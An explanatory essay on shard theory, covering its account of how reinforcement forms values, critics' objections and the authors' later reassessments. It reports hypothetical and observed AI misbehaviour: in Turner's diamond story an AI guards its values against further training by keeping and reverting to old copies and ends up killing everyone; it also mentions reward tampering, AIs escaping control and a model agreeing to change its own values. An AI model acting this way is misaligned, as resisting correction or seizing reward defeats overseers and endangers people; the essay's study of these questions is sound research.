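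The concept of a shard is now broad enough to cover both the baby's shard, which began as a handful of reflexes, and Udell's larger shards, which are intelligent enough to scheme against one another. Learning might turn the first kind into the second, but the juice story doesn't show how a collection of habits would acquire its own strategy, separate from the planner that all the shards share.

### The behaviour it was meant to explain

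Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner proposed that this happens because nearly all the rewards people get for helping others come in face-to-face encounters, perhaps through an inborn response to smiles. The shards formed by those rewards would be most active in similar situations, so a child you can see would affect your decisions more than one you only know about. They offered this as an alternative to the view that people evolved a special preference for their neighbours, which would require genes to identify complicated social concepts.

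Pope and Turner explained Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the same way. Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but in the best-known version about 65% of the volunteers went to the maximum of 450 volts. Pope and Turner suggested that children are often rewarded for obeying parents and teachers, and that an official-looking experiment with an authority figure in charge activates the shards they developed then. They did not claim they could derive the 65% figure, but their explanation fits Milgram's finding that far fewer people obeyed when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone.

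Both accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence for shard theory. Almost any theory of learning implies that people behave differently in different situations, and that resemblance to past situations matters. To support shard theory in particular, somebody would need to show that differences in people's reward histories predict differences in their behaviour. For example, adults whose parents rarely rewarded obedience should stop giving shocks sooner. Pope and Turner offered no such data.

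Pope and Turner anticipated the complaint that shards could explain anything, and replied with a made-up claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. To explain this, a shard theorist has to find past rewards that would have strengthened timidity near sunflowers. There are none, so the theory implies that the effect doesn't exist. The reply shows that a shard explanation needs a history of rewards behind it. But nobody believed the sunflower claim anyway, and a theorist could invent a history for it, perhaps one of strict grandparents who kept large gardens. The theory rules something out only when somebody knows the actual history, and in the human examples Pope and Turner were guessing at it.

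Pope and Turner also used shards to explain the sunk cost effect, in which people often continue with a bad project because of what they have already put into it. They proposed that the shards active at any moment tend to favour the current activity, and that its concrete benefits activate shards more strongly than the imagined benefits of an alternative. They acknowledged, however, that the theory gives the wrong answer for a sunk-cost experiment on pigeons.

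*Sunk Cost*, by Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, shows how such experiments work and how hard they are to interpret. Eight pigeons learned that a key of one colour gave food after 30 pecks and a key of another colour after 15. In the test, each bird first made between 5 and 25 pecks on the 30-peck colour, then could either finish the 30 or switch to the other colour and make 15. When both choices required 15 more pecks, the birds chose to finish 70.6% of the time. When finishing required 20 more and switching only 15, they still chose to finish 43.8% of the time. In the first session where they chose between the colours without pecking beforehand, they picked the 30-peck colour only 26.2% of the time, so the earlier pecks seem to explain their preference for finishing.

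During training, staying with the first colour and switching had led to food equally often. A simple count of past rewards therefore doesn't explain why the birds preferred to stay, although Pope and Turner's idea that active shards favour the current activity might. In an earlier experiment that Pattison and colleagues describe, however, pigeons could abandon a trial at any time and start another that would probably need fewer pecks. They generally did so when a signal showed how many pecks they had made, and persisted when there was no signal. Persistence in that case may come from uncertainty about how much work is left rather than attachment to the current course.

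A failure in pigeons is weak evidence about people. But it is better evidence than the sunflowers that the theory can be wrong about something, because the authors had to accept the result of the pigeon experiment.

### What the theory claimed for AI

The main claim about AI was that training would usually produce an agent with several goals, each active in different contexts. Many earlier arguments had assumed a single goal. In a discussion of the theory on the Alignment Forum, Turner gave the example of an agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always in the right half. Turner expected the agent to learn separate influences, such as one that favours moving right and another that favours approaching red things, rather than a single goal of reaching the exit that guided every route it planned. In a new maze, the agent would competently go right if nothing was red, or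 to a red square if it saw one.

Udell gave the crudeness of credit assignment as a reason to expect this. Anything that regularly helps to bring reward during training gains some lasting influence, whether or not the trainers intended it. Udell thought this made it fairly easy to get an agent to care about a particular thing to some degree, as long as caring about it brought additional reward. The difficulty would be that the agent came to care about other things too.

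If an AI's values are a mixture, alignment can partly succeed. Udell imagined an AI with a few shards that care about human values and many that care about things no human would want. As the AI became more intelligent, the human-friendly shards would bargain with the rest on humanity's behalf. Even if they won only a small share of everything within the AI's reach, that share could be enormously valuable. Turner likewise thought the mixture need not be perfect, because the stronger the AI's good shards were, the more weight human welfare would have.

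This differs importantly from the view that an AI with slightly wrong values is as bad as one with completely wrong values. The difference depends on the weaker shards keeping their share of influence. That is doubtful, because the theory also claims that agent-like shards, which pursue one goal strategically in every context, should gain power over the others. For instance, a strategic health-shard will steer a person away from sweet shops, so the sweets-shard never gets the reward that would maintain it.

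Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who was not on Turner's team, described a simple model of this process. Each shard has a score z, and the agent follows shard i with probability

P(i) = exp(zi) / Σj exp(zj)

Two shards with scores of zero each prevail half the time. If reward raises one shard's score to 3 while the other stays at zero, the weaker shard's share falls to 4.7%, and at a score of 6 it falls to 0.25%. Udell's hope therefore requires the human-friendly shards to be among the strategic ones, or the strong shards to have some reason to honour a bargain with the weak. Udell assumed that the shards would negotiate and did not explain why they wouldn't eliminate their rivals instead.

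### Chan's nine theses

Chan's summary of December 2022, written after conversations with Turner, is the most useful list of what the theory claimed. It consists of nine theses, given here in slightly simplified form:

1. Agents are well modelled as being made of shards.
2. Shards generally care about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not about raw sensations or reward.
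3. Active shards bid for plans in ways shaped by reinforcement learning.
4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent is optimising for.
5. Shards that behave like agents will seize power.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes, and relatively little on the architecture of its network.
7. People can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.
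8. People trying to align AI need not treat "goal misgeneralization" as a problem.
9. The theory gives a good account of how people come to have their values.

The fourth thesis is the claim about reward from Turner's July essay, and someone could accept it without believing in shards at all.

For the sixth, Chan gave the example of an agent that begins with low expectations of every action and always takes the one it currently rates highest. Once it finds a path that brings any reward, it follows that path forever, no matter how much better the others are. Shard theorists expected a milder version of this in almost all reinforcement learning. They sometimes added that two networks of different design would end up with similar values if they received the same experiences in the same order, which Chan considered very controversial.

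The theory's usefulness depends on the seventh thesis, which requires values to depend on training in a way that people can predict and then exploit. Turner tried to do this in his proposal for an AI that cares about diamonds. If small accidents of training change the outcome unpredictably, the seventh thesis could be false even if the sixth is true.

The eighth claim is worded more boldly than the idea behind it. Goal misgeneralization happens when a network learns to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. Shard theorists agreed that this happens, but thought it could be harmless or even helpful, since an imperfect reward and an imperfect response to it might together produce good values. A developer who understood how values form could then aim for good values directly, without first writing down a perfect reward.

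Chan warned that the list might misrepresent Turner's team in places, so if a thesis fails, Pope or Turner may not have claimed it. Other people have still found the list a useful checklist. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion, started from the same nine theses. One participant had long objected that a single strategic shard would eventually take control, making the shard model obsolete. The participant then noticed that the fifth thesis predicts something very similar, and wondered whether shard theory describes finished minds or only a stage in their development.

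The first three theses have a more basic problem. Chan could not find a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for identifying the shards in a given network. Without either, an experimenter who shows that an agent behaves differently in different contexts cannot easily show that shards are the reason.

### Promised predictions

Udell wrote that researchers could immediately check some of shard theory's confident predictions in existing reinforcement learning agents, and some less confident ones in language models. The overview promised later posts that would describe experiments and preregister predictions, meaning that the team would publish them before seeing the results. For Udell, success would mean predicting a network's values from its schedule of rewards.

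Udell based his guess that the attempt would probably fail on how such attempts usually turn out. The overview argued that the work was still worth doing because rival accounts of learned values had little support either. Turner was similarly cautious in the discussion where he gave the maze example. He said it may have been a mistake to call the work "shard theory" so early, and that it made some informal predictions but not yet precise ones.

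## The authors' later verdict on their theory

Turner says he worked on shard theory from February to December 2022. He then turned to experiments, and the theory posts stopped with much of the announced material still unpublished. He and Pope have since said a good deal about which parts of the theory they still believe.

### Why the theory posts stopped

Turner explained the silence most frankly in a LessWrong exchange with Ngo, who was frustrated that people called shard theory a theory. Turner replied that he had more to write but "got stuck and burned out before I could get past the 101-level content". He probably wrote this in December 2023 or soon after, because he mentioned LessWrong's review of 2022 posts in a footnote, and the site holds each review about a year later.

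Part of the trouble was that some people told him everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago. He thought those people didn't understand it, though he assured Ngo that he didn't mean him. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions.

His remaining reason bears more directly on whether the theory is true. He had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards active in different situations, so more theorising seemed less important to him. That suspicion is close to the first of Chan's nine theses, and most of the others are of little interest without it. Turner told Ngo that he found evidence for it later, in the maze study of March 2023. He therefore published the main essays before he had confirmed their central claim in any network.

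In October 2024 Turner gave a similar account of the decision. He said AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to bring up shard theory when they asked how he had done it. Turner says he came up with steering vectors then.

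Neither account mentions a failed prediction, which gives some support to Turner's view that he left the theory unfinished without losing faith in it. But he had hardly tested it by then, so it had few chances to fail.

Turner's *shard theory confirmed* (April 2023) is a joke and should not count as evidence. Engineers split the files of a large model into pieces called shards, and Turner pretends that the 46 shards of the language model GPT-NeoX-20B prove the theory. He also mocks himself for spending months on arguments before running an experiment, and he later made a similar criticism of himself seriously.

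### What Turner still defended

Turner's review, which ranked his reward essay above his other 2022 posts, seems to date from about the time of his exchange with Ngo. In it he wished he had written the essay more plainly, with less LessWrong jargon. He also argued that people still needed the essay, citing a recent workshop where he had heard Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, present reward maximisation as the result of reinforcement learning. Bengio later led the 2025 paper about an agent that takes over the memory location holding its reward.

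When Turner objected, Bengio was incredulous. A commenter suggested that Bengio was describing what training selects for, while Turner was describing the trained network's goals. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant the trained network, because Bengio's next slide cited Cohen's paper, though Bengio later seemed to retreat from the claim. If Turner remembers the talk correctly, the people who told him that everyone already knew this were wrong. The talk does not support his prediction about trained agents, since Bengio could have been right about the outcome even if he was wrong about the definition.

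In the same review, Turner said he was now "less wedded" to the practical advice he had drawn from the theory, which was to work out which shards would form and make sure that none of them cared about bad things such as reward. He no longer expected networks to be agents themselves. He thought the AIs with the most impact would be language models equipped with tools and supporting software, and that the language model itself would be only a tool.

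This forecast was about which systems would matter, and it left open whether shards form. The part about language models with tools has held up well, but the claim that the models are mere tools is harder to defend. In 2026 Turner opened a talk by describing a swarm of AIs that "went rogue". If language models act as agents, then by his own reasoning it is worth asking again which motives their training strengthens. He had already returned to that question in his 2025 defence of the reward essay, where he wrote that reinforcement learning can strengthen shards that seek reward.

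Turner's most general verdict dates from October 2024, when he wrote that shard theory was "broadly correct". He summarised what he meant in three postulates:

1. What a trained network does depends on intermediate concepts that it computes, such as whether a sentence is about cars.
2. Influences on its decisions specialise according to those concepts. For instance, a language model might learn to write more positively when its concept of cars is active.
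3. Its overall behaviour is the combined output of these influences, which are the shards.

In support, he said that he and his team had expected the maze network to have several contextual goals, looked for them and found them. He also thought that later work suggested shard-based reasoning helps predict how AIs behave in new situations. This is the best case either author has made for the theory, because it includes a prediction that came true as well as explanations of things people already knew.

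The three postulates are much weaker than the 2022 claims. They roughly match Chan's first thesis and part of the third. They do not cover strategic shards seizing power, trainers reliably shaping an agent's values through the reward schedule, or how the brain is wired at birth. Almost any neural network researcher would accept the first postulate. Someone could agree that this version of shard theory is broadly correct and still doubt most of what made the theory useful for alignment.

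Turner also regretted how he had presented the theory. He wished he had called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had confused people. He also wished he had set out his claims as separate propositions, which are easier to criticise and make it "easier to tell when you're messing up". This is his most serious self-criticism, because it concerns his own ability to notice errors as well as other people's ability to follow him. Chan, an outsider, had listed something like those propositions in 2022.

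Turner found the theory harder to apply to chatbots than to people or to a network that solves mazes. The maze network's candidate shards are fairly obvious, because it may be drawn to the cheese or to a corner. He did not find it obvious what the shards of Gemini Pro, one of Google's language models, would be. He still considered the frame "highly productive" for language models. An example of a chatbot's shards, and of something they predicted, would have made this claim more convincing.

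Turner was confident enough in the claim about reward to criticise his own earlier work. His papers on power-seeking had treated reward as the agent's goal without saying so, and in October 2024 he said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the best known of them, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. He was still proud of the mathematics and of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but he worried that the paper misled people into thinking that results about optimal policies could predict what real training would produce.

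### Pope's account

Pope gave his fullest later account in an interview on AXRP in June 2023. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether shard theory made any falsifiable predictions, Pope said that most of its successes were retrodictions about people. He also counted in its favour that engineers trying to build capable AI systems had arrived at much the same combination of prediction and reward that he believes the brain uses, and that the values of language models, so far as they have any, change a lot with context.

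Both facts were already known when he cited them. The second also makes chatbots awkward for Turner, because it is hard to say which shards a model has if it can adopt almost any values depending on the prompt. This variability counts against a single fixed goal, but it fits any account in which behaviour depends on context, not just shard theory.

Pope made one prediction, that developers might manage to build a system that optimised for roughly the same thing in every context but would find it useless. His example was a language model that researchers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. It steered every conversation toward a wedding party, and when it couldn't get there, it reportedly ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party.

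The prediction is too vague to test as stated. AlphaGo tries to win from every position and is very useful at what it does, so Pope must have meant systems with more general uses. As Filan pointed out, steering any conversation towards a wedding takes some flexibility. An AI could pursue one goal by many means, including being helpful for as long as that served the goal. Such an AI would look useful, and an observer would have trouble telling it apart from one with the mixture of goals that Pope expected.

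Pope also doubted that anyone would find a learning method qualitatively better than prediction combined with reinforcement. He argued that most alternatives would either fail or turn out to be the same method in another form. His claim is hard to refute because he did not say how different a new method would have to be to count as a counterexample.

Pope's account in the interview differed from what others had taken the theory to claim. Chan's sixth thesis holds that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes and relatively little on the design of its network. In a note added to the interview, Pope wrote that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent", citing a study in which image classifiers of different designs learned to recognise images in a similar order. This result fits Chan's claim about design but is evidence against the claim about training.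 But image classifiers may be a poor guide to how values form, because they don't choose their own experiences. An agent does, so an early habit can determine what it learns about later.

The other difference concerns genes. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, they went straight to the sprayer, although its water had only ever been unpleasant. Pope accepted Byrnes's explanation that genes supply a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt and becomes connected to whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt. On this account, when the body runs short of salt, this connection allows genes to make the sprayer attractive.

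Pope did not see this as a great departure from reinforcement learning. But it weakens the test in the sunflower example, which relied on the absence of any relevant rewards. The rats sought out the sprayer despite having had no good experiences with it. The theory can accommodate them by adding an inborn circuit, which is plausible for something as vital as salt. But each such addition makes it harder to rule out a behaviour from the absence of past rewards.

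When Filan remarked that Pope's optimism about AI seemed to rest mostly on other facts about deep learning, Pope answered that shard theory showed that prediction plus reinforcement can produce real values, so the approach is not doomed from the start. He didn't think anyone could get much more out of the theory alone. He pointed out that some humans are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about humans.

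This also explains why Pope's research looked so much like that of other alignment researchers. Filan had expected shard theorists to try to imitate human childhood. Pope thought ordinary training already resembled human learning closely enough, and that further imitation would either make little difference or make things worse. If he was right, someone who accepted shard theory would choose what to work on in much the same way as other alignment researchers.

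Pope does not seem to have published a general reassessment since then. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile, covers his prizewinning essay on why human evolution is a poor guide to what AI will do, but does not mention shard theory. It reports that he put the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1% and was more worried about people using AI for censorship or to halt social progress.

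### The parts they left unfinished

The 2022 essays announced or implied several further developments of the theory. In October 2024, Turner still described these as its unexplored "interesting aspects". He wrote that he and Pope had not got far with them because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions.

The largest gap in the theory is its account of how shards bargain. In an exchange before his reply to Ngo, Turner agreed that the theory had little to offer on cases between simple reflexes and shards that negotiate like rational agents. He mentioned models he hadn't published and a line of research proposed by an applicant to his mentoring programme. He did not say the idea had failed, which suggests he saw the work as postponed.

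By June 2023, Pope had abandoned a strong version of the theory, in which shards would make every trade that benefited them. These trades included a kind of insurance, in which each shard gave up some influence in one situation to gain some in another. He had come to think this would take far too much computation. To set fair terms, the brain would have to predict every context it might meet and work out what each shard would favor there. If forty yes-or-no features are enough to describe a context, there are about a trillion contexts.

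Pope's argument is a good reason to doubt that shards would bargain perfectly, but they might still strike rough bargains, as people often do without considering every contingency. The argument does weaken Udell's hope that human-friendly shards would bargain for a lasting share of influence. If the shards can't foresee most of the contexts that will arise, a friendly shard may agree to terms that leave it with no influence in the situations that matter most.

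A related question is how an agent's values change when it reflects on them. In the same earlier exchange, Turner said he was writing pseudocode, a rough outline of a program, for how an agent made of shards might plan while reflecting on itself. He doesn't appear to have published it.

Pope approached the question as a matter of safety. He disliked that a person can adopt a completely different moral philosophy by thinking, without any outward sign, and was glad that GPT-4's parameters changed only when its developers trained it. He had also been asking successive OpenAI models about changes of values. One question described a button that would make the AI hate humans. Pope presented the argument that an AI that hated humans would have good reason to press the button, so the AI should press it now.

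An early model, text-davinci-001, agreed to press the button. The later text-davinci-003 refused but couldn't find the flaw in the argument. GPT-4 recognised that the argument confused the model's current values with those it would have afterwards. Pope considered this a clear improvement and thought OpenAI had probably not trained for it directly. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person's informal questioning, and a model that can explain why it shouldn't press a button might still press a real one. The theory of reflection itself was postponed, and neither author reported a result that counted against it.

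Laws connecting rewards to values would have mattered most in practice. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* topic page defines the programme as the study of how "training variables" relate to learned values. A quantitative law would make it possible to predict how strongly each shard would be active in a new situation, given a record of which actions earned reward in which situations. It would supply the activations ai(c) in the earlier bidding formula before anyone saw what the agent did.

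In his October 2024 reflection, Turner neither gives such a law nor announces work on one. Pope's 2023 project was more empirical. His team wanted to run two versions of a language model through a wide range of conversations, automatically group the conversations by what happened in them, and check what share of each group came from each version. For example, if the model shows a fondness for geese in one group, and 80% of that group came from the version with extra training, then the extra training probably made the model fonder of geese, even if nobody had thought to measure that.

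With such a tool, researchers could try many training methods and see what each one did to a model, without needing a theory to predict it. That would be useful whether or not shards exist. Both authors in effect abandoned the search for quantitative laws by moving to work that did not need them. Neither announced that he was giving up, and no result had shown the search to be hopeless.

Turner explicitly postponed the last item, a formal theory. In October 2024 he wrote that he thought one was possible and hoped to supervise work on it. Pope had suggested a possible starting point on AXRP, which was to describe a person or a model as a set of rules for switching between goals. Someone pursues one goal until a certain sight or thought prompts them to switch to another. In the 2022 picture, many shards instead influence every decision at once, so anyone formalizing the theory would have to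 choose between the two or combine them. No formal version seems to have appeared in the two years since Turner wrote about it.

### Turner's views on AI risk

Turner's statements about the danger of AI are only loosely connected to shard theory. The clearest link is in a March 2024 essay that criticised well-known arguments for expecting catastrophe. Turner objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dismissal of reinforcement learning as a way to make useful and safe systems. He pointed out that reinforcement learning from human ratings was among the best tools available for aligning AI, and that GPT-4 depended on it. He also asked whether the people who first wrote that such training makes agents maximise reward had ever examined how it would affect a large language model.

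Here Turner reuses the 2022 point about definitions to reject one argument for catastrophe. One commenter thought this was unfair to Bostrom, who had been writing about agents that act by themselves in the world, not about models whose answers people rate. Another commenter noted that Turner had included disclaimers that he was not arguing for optimism about future AI.

Turner became more hopeful about some technical problems. In October 2024 he wrote that reality had turned out "much friendlier and softer" than he had imagined between 2018 and 2021, because AI had learned language and widely shared concepts instead of emerging from competition in simulated games. In 2025 he wrote that getting an AI to have good values, or to accept correction, seemed much easier than he had thought in mid-2022. But he also thought a trained AI was more likely to pursue reward directly than he had previously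 believed.

By 2026 Turner was issuing public warnings about AI. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reported in July that he had resigned from Google DeepMind. In *why i left google deepmind* (2026), he wrote that he left because the company had sold AI to the military without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. He argued elsewhere that giving AIs control of weapons would make it possible for a less capable misaligned AI to take over. He also wrote that companies were in an extremely dangerous race towards superintelligence, and that governments should protect people from AI that gets out of control.

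At a summit in Delhi on 23 October 2026, Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026). He said nobody would have to instruct an AI to do it, and that the outcome "depends on what we do next". He called for slowing the largest training runs.

These warnings are compatible with Turner's earlier criticism, because a person can reject one argument for catastrophe and still fear it for other reasons. He does not appear to have presented them as a change of mind about shards or reward. He based them on the conduct of companies and governments and on recent cases of AI systems escaping control. Pope's figure of less than 1% dates from more than two years earlier and may refer to a narrower kind of disaster, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Still,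 such a wide gap between the theory's two main authors is consistent with Pope's remark that shard theory alone isn't enough to predict how things will turn out.

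## The critics' verdict and the authors' replies

Some critics of shard theory thought it was mostly true but already known, while the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought an important part of it was false. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that it would work for an AI capable enough to worry about. Turner answered all of these objections, some more successfully than others.

### Whether the theory was new

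A LessWrong reviewer of *The shard theory of human values* judged that most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. The reviewer said most of these had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which explains the brain as a machine for predicting its own input, or in models of the mind as many agents. The original claims seemed "somewhat confused" to the reviewer, who cited as examples the claim that genes cannot reach human values and some naive intuitions about reinforcement learning.

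The reviewer also thought the new vocabulary did harm, because someone who learns to say "shard" will have trouble finding the existing research, and a neuroscientist will have trouble joining the discussion. But the reviewer credited the essay with getting some people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

Other readers saw precedents for shard theory. The commenter GeneSmith was struck by an account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in the book *The Hungry Brain*. Each region of the lamprey's brain handles one behaviour, such as fleeing or clamping onto a rock, and sends a "bid" whose strength depends on the situation to a structure called the striatum, which picks the strongest. Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of posts on subagents, pointed out that his model also had competing bids and a selection mechanism shaped by reinforcement. Chan had contrasted shards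 with subagents, but he agreed that Sotala's model was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind.

GeneSmith took the lamprey as evidence that shard theory was right. The lamprey does support the idea of competing bids, but only because neuroscientists already had that idea. Pope and Turner didn't hide that they drew on earlier work. CHAI's summary describes the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning, and the dispute is about what they added to these.

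*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) gives a short derivation of part of the theory from machine learning. A system can choose actions by direct optimisation, working out the best one afresh each time, or by amortised optimisation, using responses stored during training. Policy gradients produce the amortised kind. If you think of reinforcement learning this way, shards, understood as cached behaviours, follow directly.

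Another commenter compared the theory to AlphaGo, which has a network for judging positions, and suggested that Pope and Turner had replaced this network with a collection of shards. The commenter doubted that the replacement changed any predictions, because a single network also learns to respond differently in different contexts. This is a worse problem than unoriginality, because if describing a system as having shards leads to the same predictions as describing it as a neural network, no experiment can favour the shard description.

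Ngo similarly complained that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it restated many machine learning researchers' default assumption that networks are just a set of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always understood that assumption to mean an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". By contrast, he had in mind heuristics that interlock and build on one another until they amount to intelligence, as the baby's habit of turning round for juice builds on her habit of grabbing it.

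That difference answers the charge that the theory adds nothing beyond "just heuristics". But it also makes the construction process the main thing the theory has to explain, and Turner admitted to a gap in that explanation.

Chan described more exactly how the theory differs from others. It is broader than the picture of a rational agent with one utility function, since the agent's parts need not be rational, but narrower than most alternatives because it requires all values to come from past reinforcement. Genes supply only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. This restriction gives shard theory most of its distinctive content. The reviewer suspected confusion here, and Turner moved some way towards the reviewer's view when he later judged it more likely that genes can access learned concepts.

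### Whether genes shape values directly

In October 2022, Miller criticised the same restriction. He argued that Pope and Turner had reinvented the blank slate, the view that people are born with a few simple drives and learn everything else. He said that allowing for an inborn taste for sugar did not distinguish their view from the blank slate, because even the strictest behaviourists of the last century allowed for that.

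His evidence came from behaviour genetics, which estimates how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. That share is a trait's heritability, and twins are the classic way to measure it. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people. If rMZ is how strongly a trait correlates between identical twins and rDZ the same for fraternal twins, then roughly

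heritability = 2 · (rMZ − rDZ)

effect of a shared home = 2 · rDZ − rMZ

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some measure of political opinion and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 0.50 and the effect of the shared home is zero. If the correlations were 0.60 and 0.45, heritability and the effect of the shared home would each be 0.30.

Real results look more like the first case. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 0.49 and the shared home typically made a negligible difference. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed studies in which religiosity, moral intuitions, attitudes to dishonesty and tastes in food were partly heritable. He added that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age.

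Turner replied that Miller had misunderstood the assumption about random wiring, and that it was compatible with reward circuits that vary with sex and age. Miller had cited evidence that genes influence where the cortex gains its insulating layer of myelin. Turner answered that this influence doesn't amount to hardcoding how to recognise a dog or how boldly to flirt.

In an earlier exchange with GeneSmith, who had also brought up twin studies, Turner argued that mathematical ability is heritable even though our ancestors faced little selection for it, so genes probably do not specify circuits for mathematics. They more likely affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons first connect there. He expected the heritability of biases to have a similar explanation.

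Turner is right that a heritability figure can't show how genes act. A gene that made sugar more rewarding would give its carriers stronger juice-shards, and a twin study would find that love of juice is heritable, even though no gene was specific to juice. Byrnes's account of disgust shows how the two kinds of influence might fit together. In his account, the grimace and the feeling are inborn, while the concept of disgust and most of its triggers are learned.

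Miller's other argument is weaker. He said that if genes couldn't build a fear of death because they can't locate the concept, they couldn't build a spine or a retina either. But Turner's point was about concepts that learning puts in unpredictable places, and a retina forms in a predictable place without learning.

The finding about shared homes is harder to deal with, and learning parameters do not explain it. Pope and Turner attributed obedience in Milgram's experiments to years of rewards from parents and teachers. Parents differ in how much they reward obedience, so if Pope and Turner are right, children who grow up together should be more alike in obedience than their genes alone would make them. Miller's list of heritable values includes obedience to traditional authority. A shard theorist could answer that nearly every home supplies enough of these rewards, or that siblings have very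 different experiences in the same home. Both answers are possible, but either one means we can't expect easily visible differences in upbringing to predict people's values. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict an AI's values from easily visible differences in training.

Better evidence would have to show how genes influence values. If they do so only through learning and reward, variants associated with religious belief, for example, should act through general traits such as sensitivity to social approval. The association should mostly disappear among people who match on those traits, and the same variants should go with different beliefs in a society that rewards different ones. If genes build circuits for particular values, the association should survive both comparisons. Another useful case would be a complicated social value that appears without any relevant history of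 reward, as the rats' attraction to the salt sprayer did. Pope already accepts an inborn circuit in the rats' case, so the remaining dispute is over how many such circuits people have and how complicated their targets can be.

Turner replied that the assumption Miller disputed was not essential to the account of how reinforcement forms shards. But he also said that if it were false, he would start wondering what else evolution had found, and would put less weight on that account.

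Miller also complained more broadly that alignment researchers ignore the sciences that study values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports him. It reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. Pope and Turner at least offered a definition. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* found that their emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that they left out top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who reads a book about factory farming and gives up meat the next day has changed what they value at every meal, without a separate history of rewards at each one.

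### An AI that values diamonds

In October 2022 Turner applied the theory to AI in detail in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about using ordinary training methods to produce an AI that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid arguments about what humans want while still testing whether trainers can get an AI to want something they chose. In the story the AI kills everyone, but Turner counts this as a success because the AI goes on to make many diamonds.

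The developers begin with a network pretrained on a large body of data, so that it already has a concept of a diamond. They train it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Then they switch to policy gradients and reward the robot for approaching a diamond. To stop it learning to approach anything shiny, they also show it sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, and penalise it for approaching those.

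The toy robot that picked up trash can show why this might work. Its two features are now "diamond" and "shiny", and both weights start at zero. It approaches a diamond, which has both features, and a reward of 1 raises each weight by 0.5. Next it sees a shiny white stone, which it approaches with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 0.62. If it approaches the stone and gets a reward of −1, the "shiny" weight falls by 0.38 to 0.12, while the "diamond" weight stays at 0.5. With more trials of both kinds, the gap between the weights widens.

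The tasks then get harder, progressing from easy to hard mazes and from easy to hard chess, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. Turner expected the diamond-shard to grow strongest because it plays a part in all of these tasks, while skill at chess helps in only some. The developers also have the AI choose between two certain diamonds and an even chance of five. They penalize it for taking the two and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so it learns to care about the expected number of diamonds.

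Eventually the AI understands its own training. It sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, so it keeps old copies of itself and reverts to one if its values drift. It also notices that its shards interfere with each other. Its wish to look at diamonds might make it stop to admire a few nearby and miss a chance to acquire a hundred elsewhere. If it fetched the hundred first, it could still look at the others later, which would better satisfy both the wish to look at diamonds and the wish to acquire them. The shards therefore agree on a common policy, which Turner called a values handshake, and the AI ends up with a stable utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

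Turner stressed that he was making up the details. His list of open questions starts with whether the shard picture applies to AI at all, and includes how to stop other shards from removing the diamond-shard. But he thought these were ordinary research problems, much easier than finding a grading rule that a superintelligence can't exploit.

Soares replied a week later in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that reaches diamonds. To make it think, the trainers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and rewarding those tasks would also promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. In the comments, Turner answered the doubt about intelligence by pointing out that his curriculum already included such tasks. He also suggested that reinforcement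 could recombine skills the agent had learned by imitation, allowing it to surpass the people it had copied. He agreed that the agent would acquire other goals along the way.

Soares also expected training to make the AI attracted to glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why the AI would have these goals "rather than" a goal about diamonds, and not both. He admitted that getting the diamond-shard to form properly was one of the steps in his story most likely to fail, but thought fairly simple measures might be enough.

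The shiny stone suggests he could be right about decoys that the trainers think of. Closeness is a harder case because the robot is near a diamond whenever it gets its reward, so nothing in those trials separates wanting diamonds to exist from wanting to be near them. Turner's own list of the finished AI's values includes being near diamonds.

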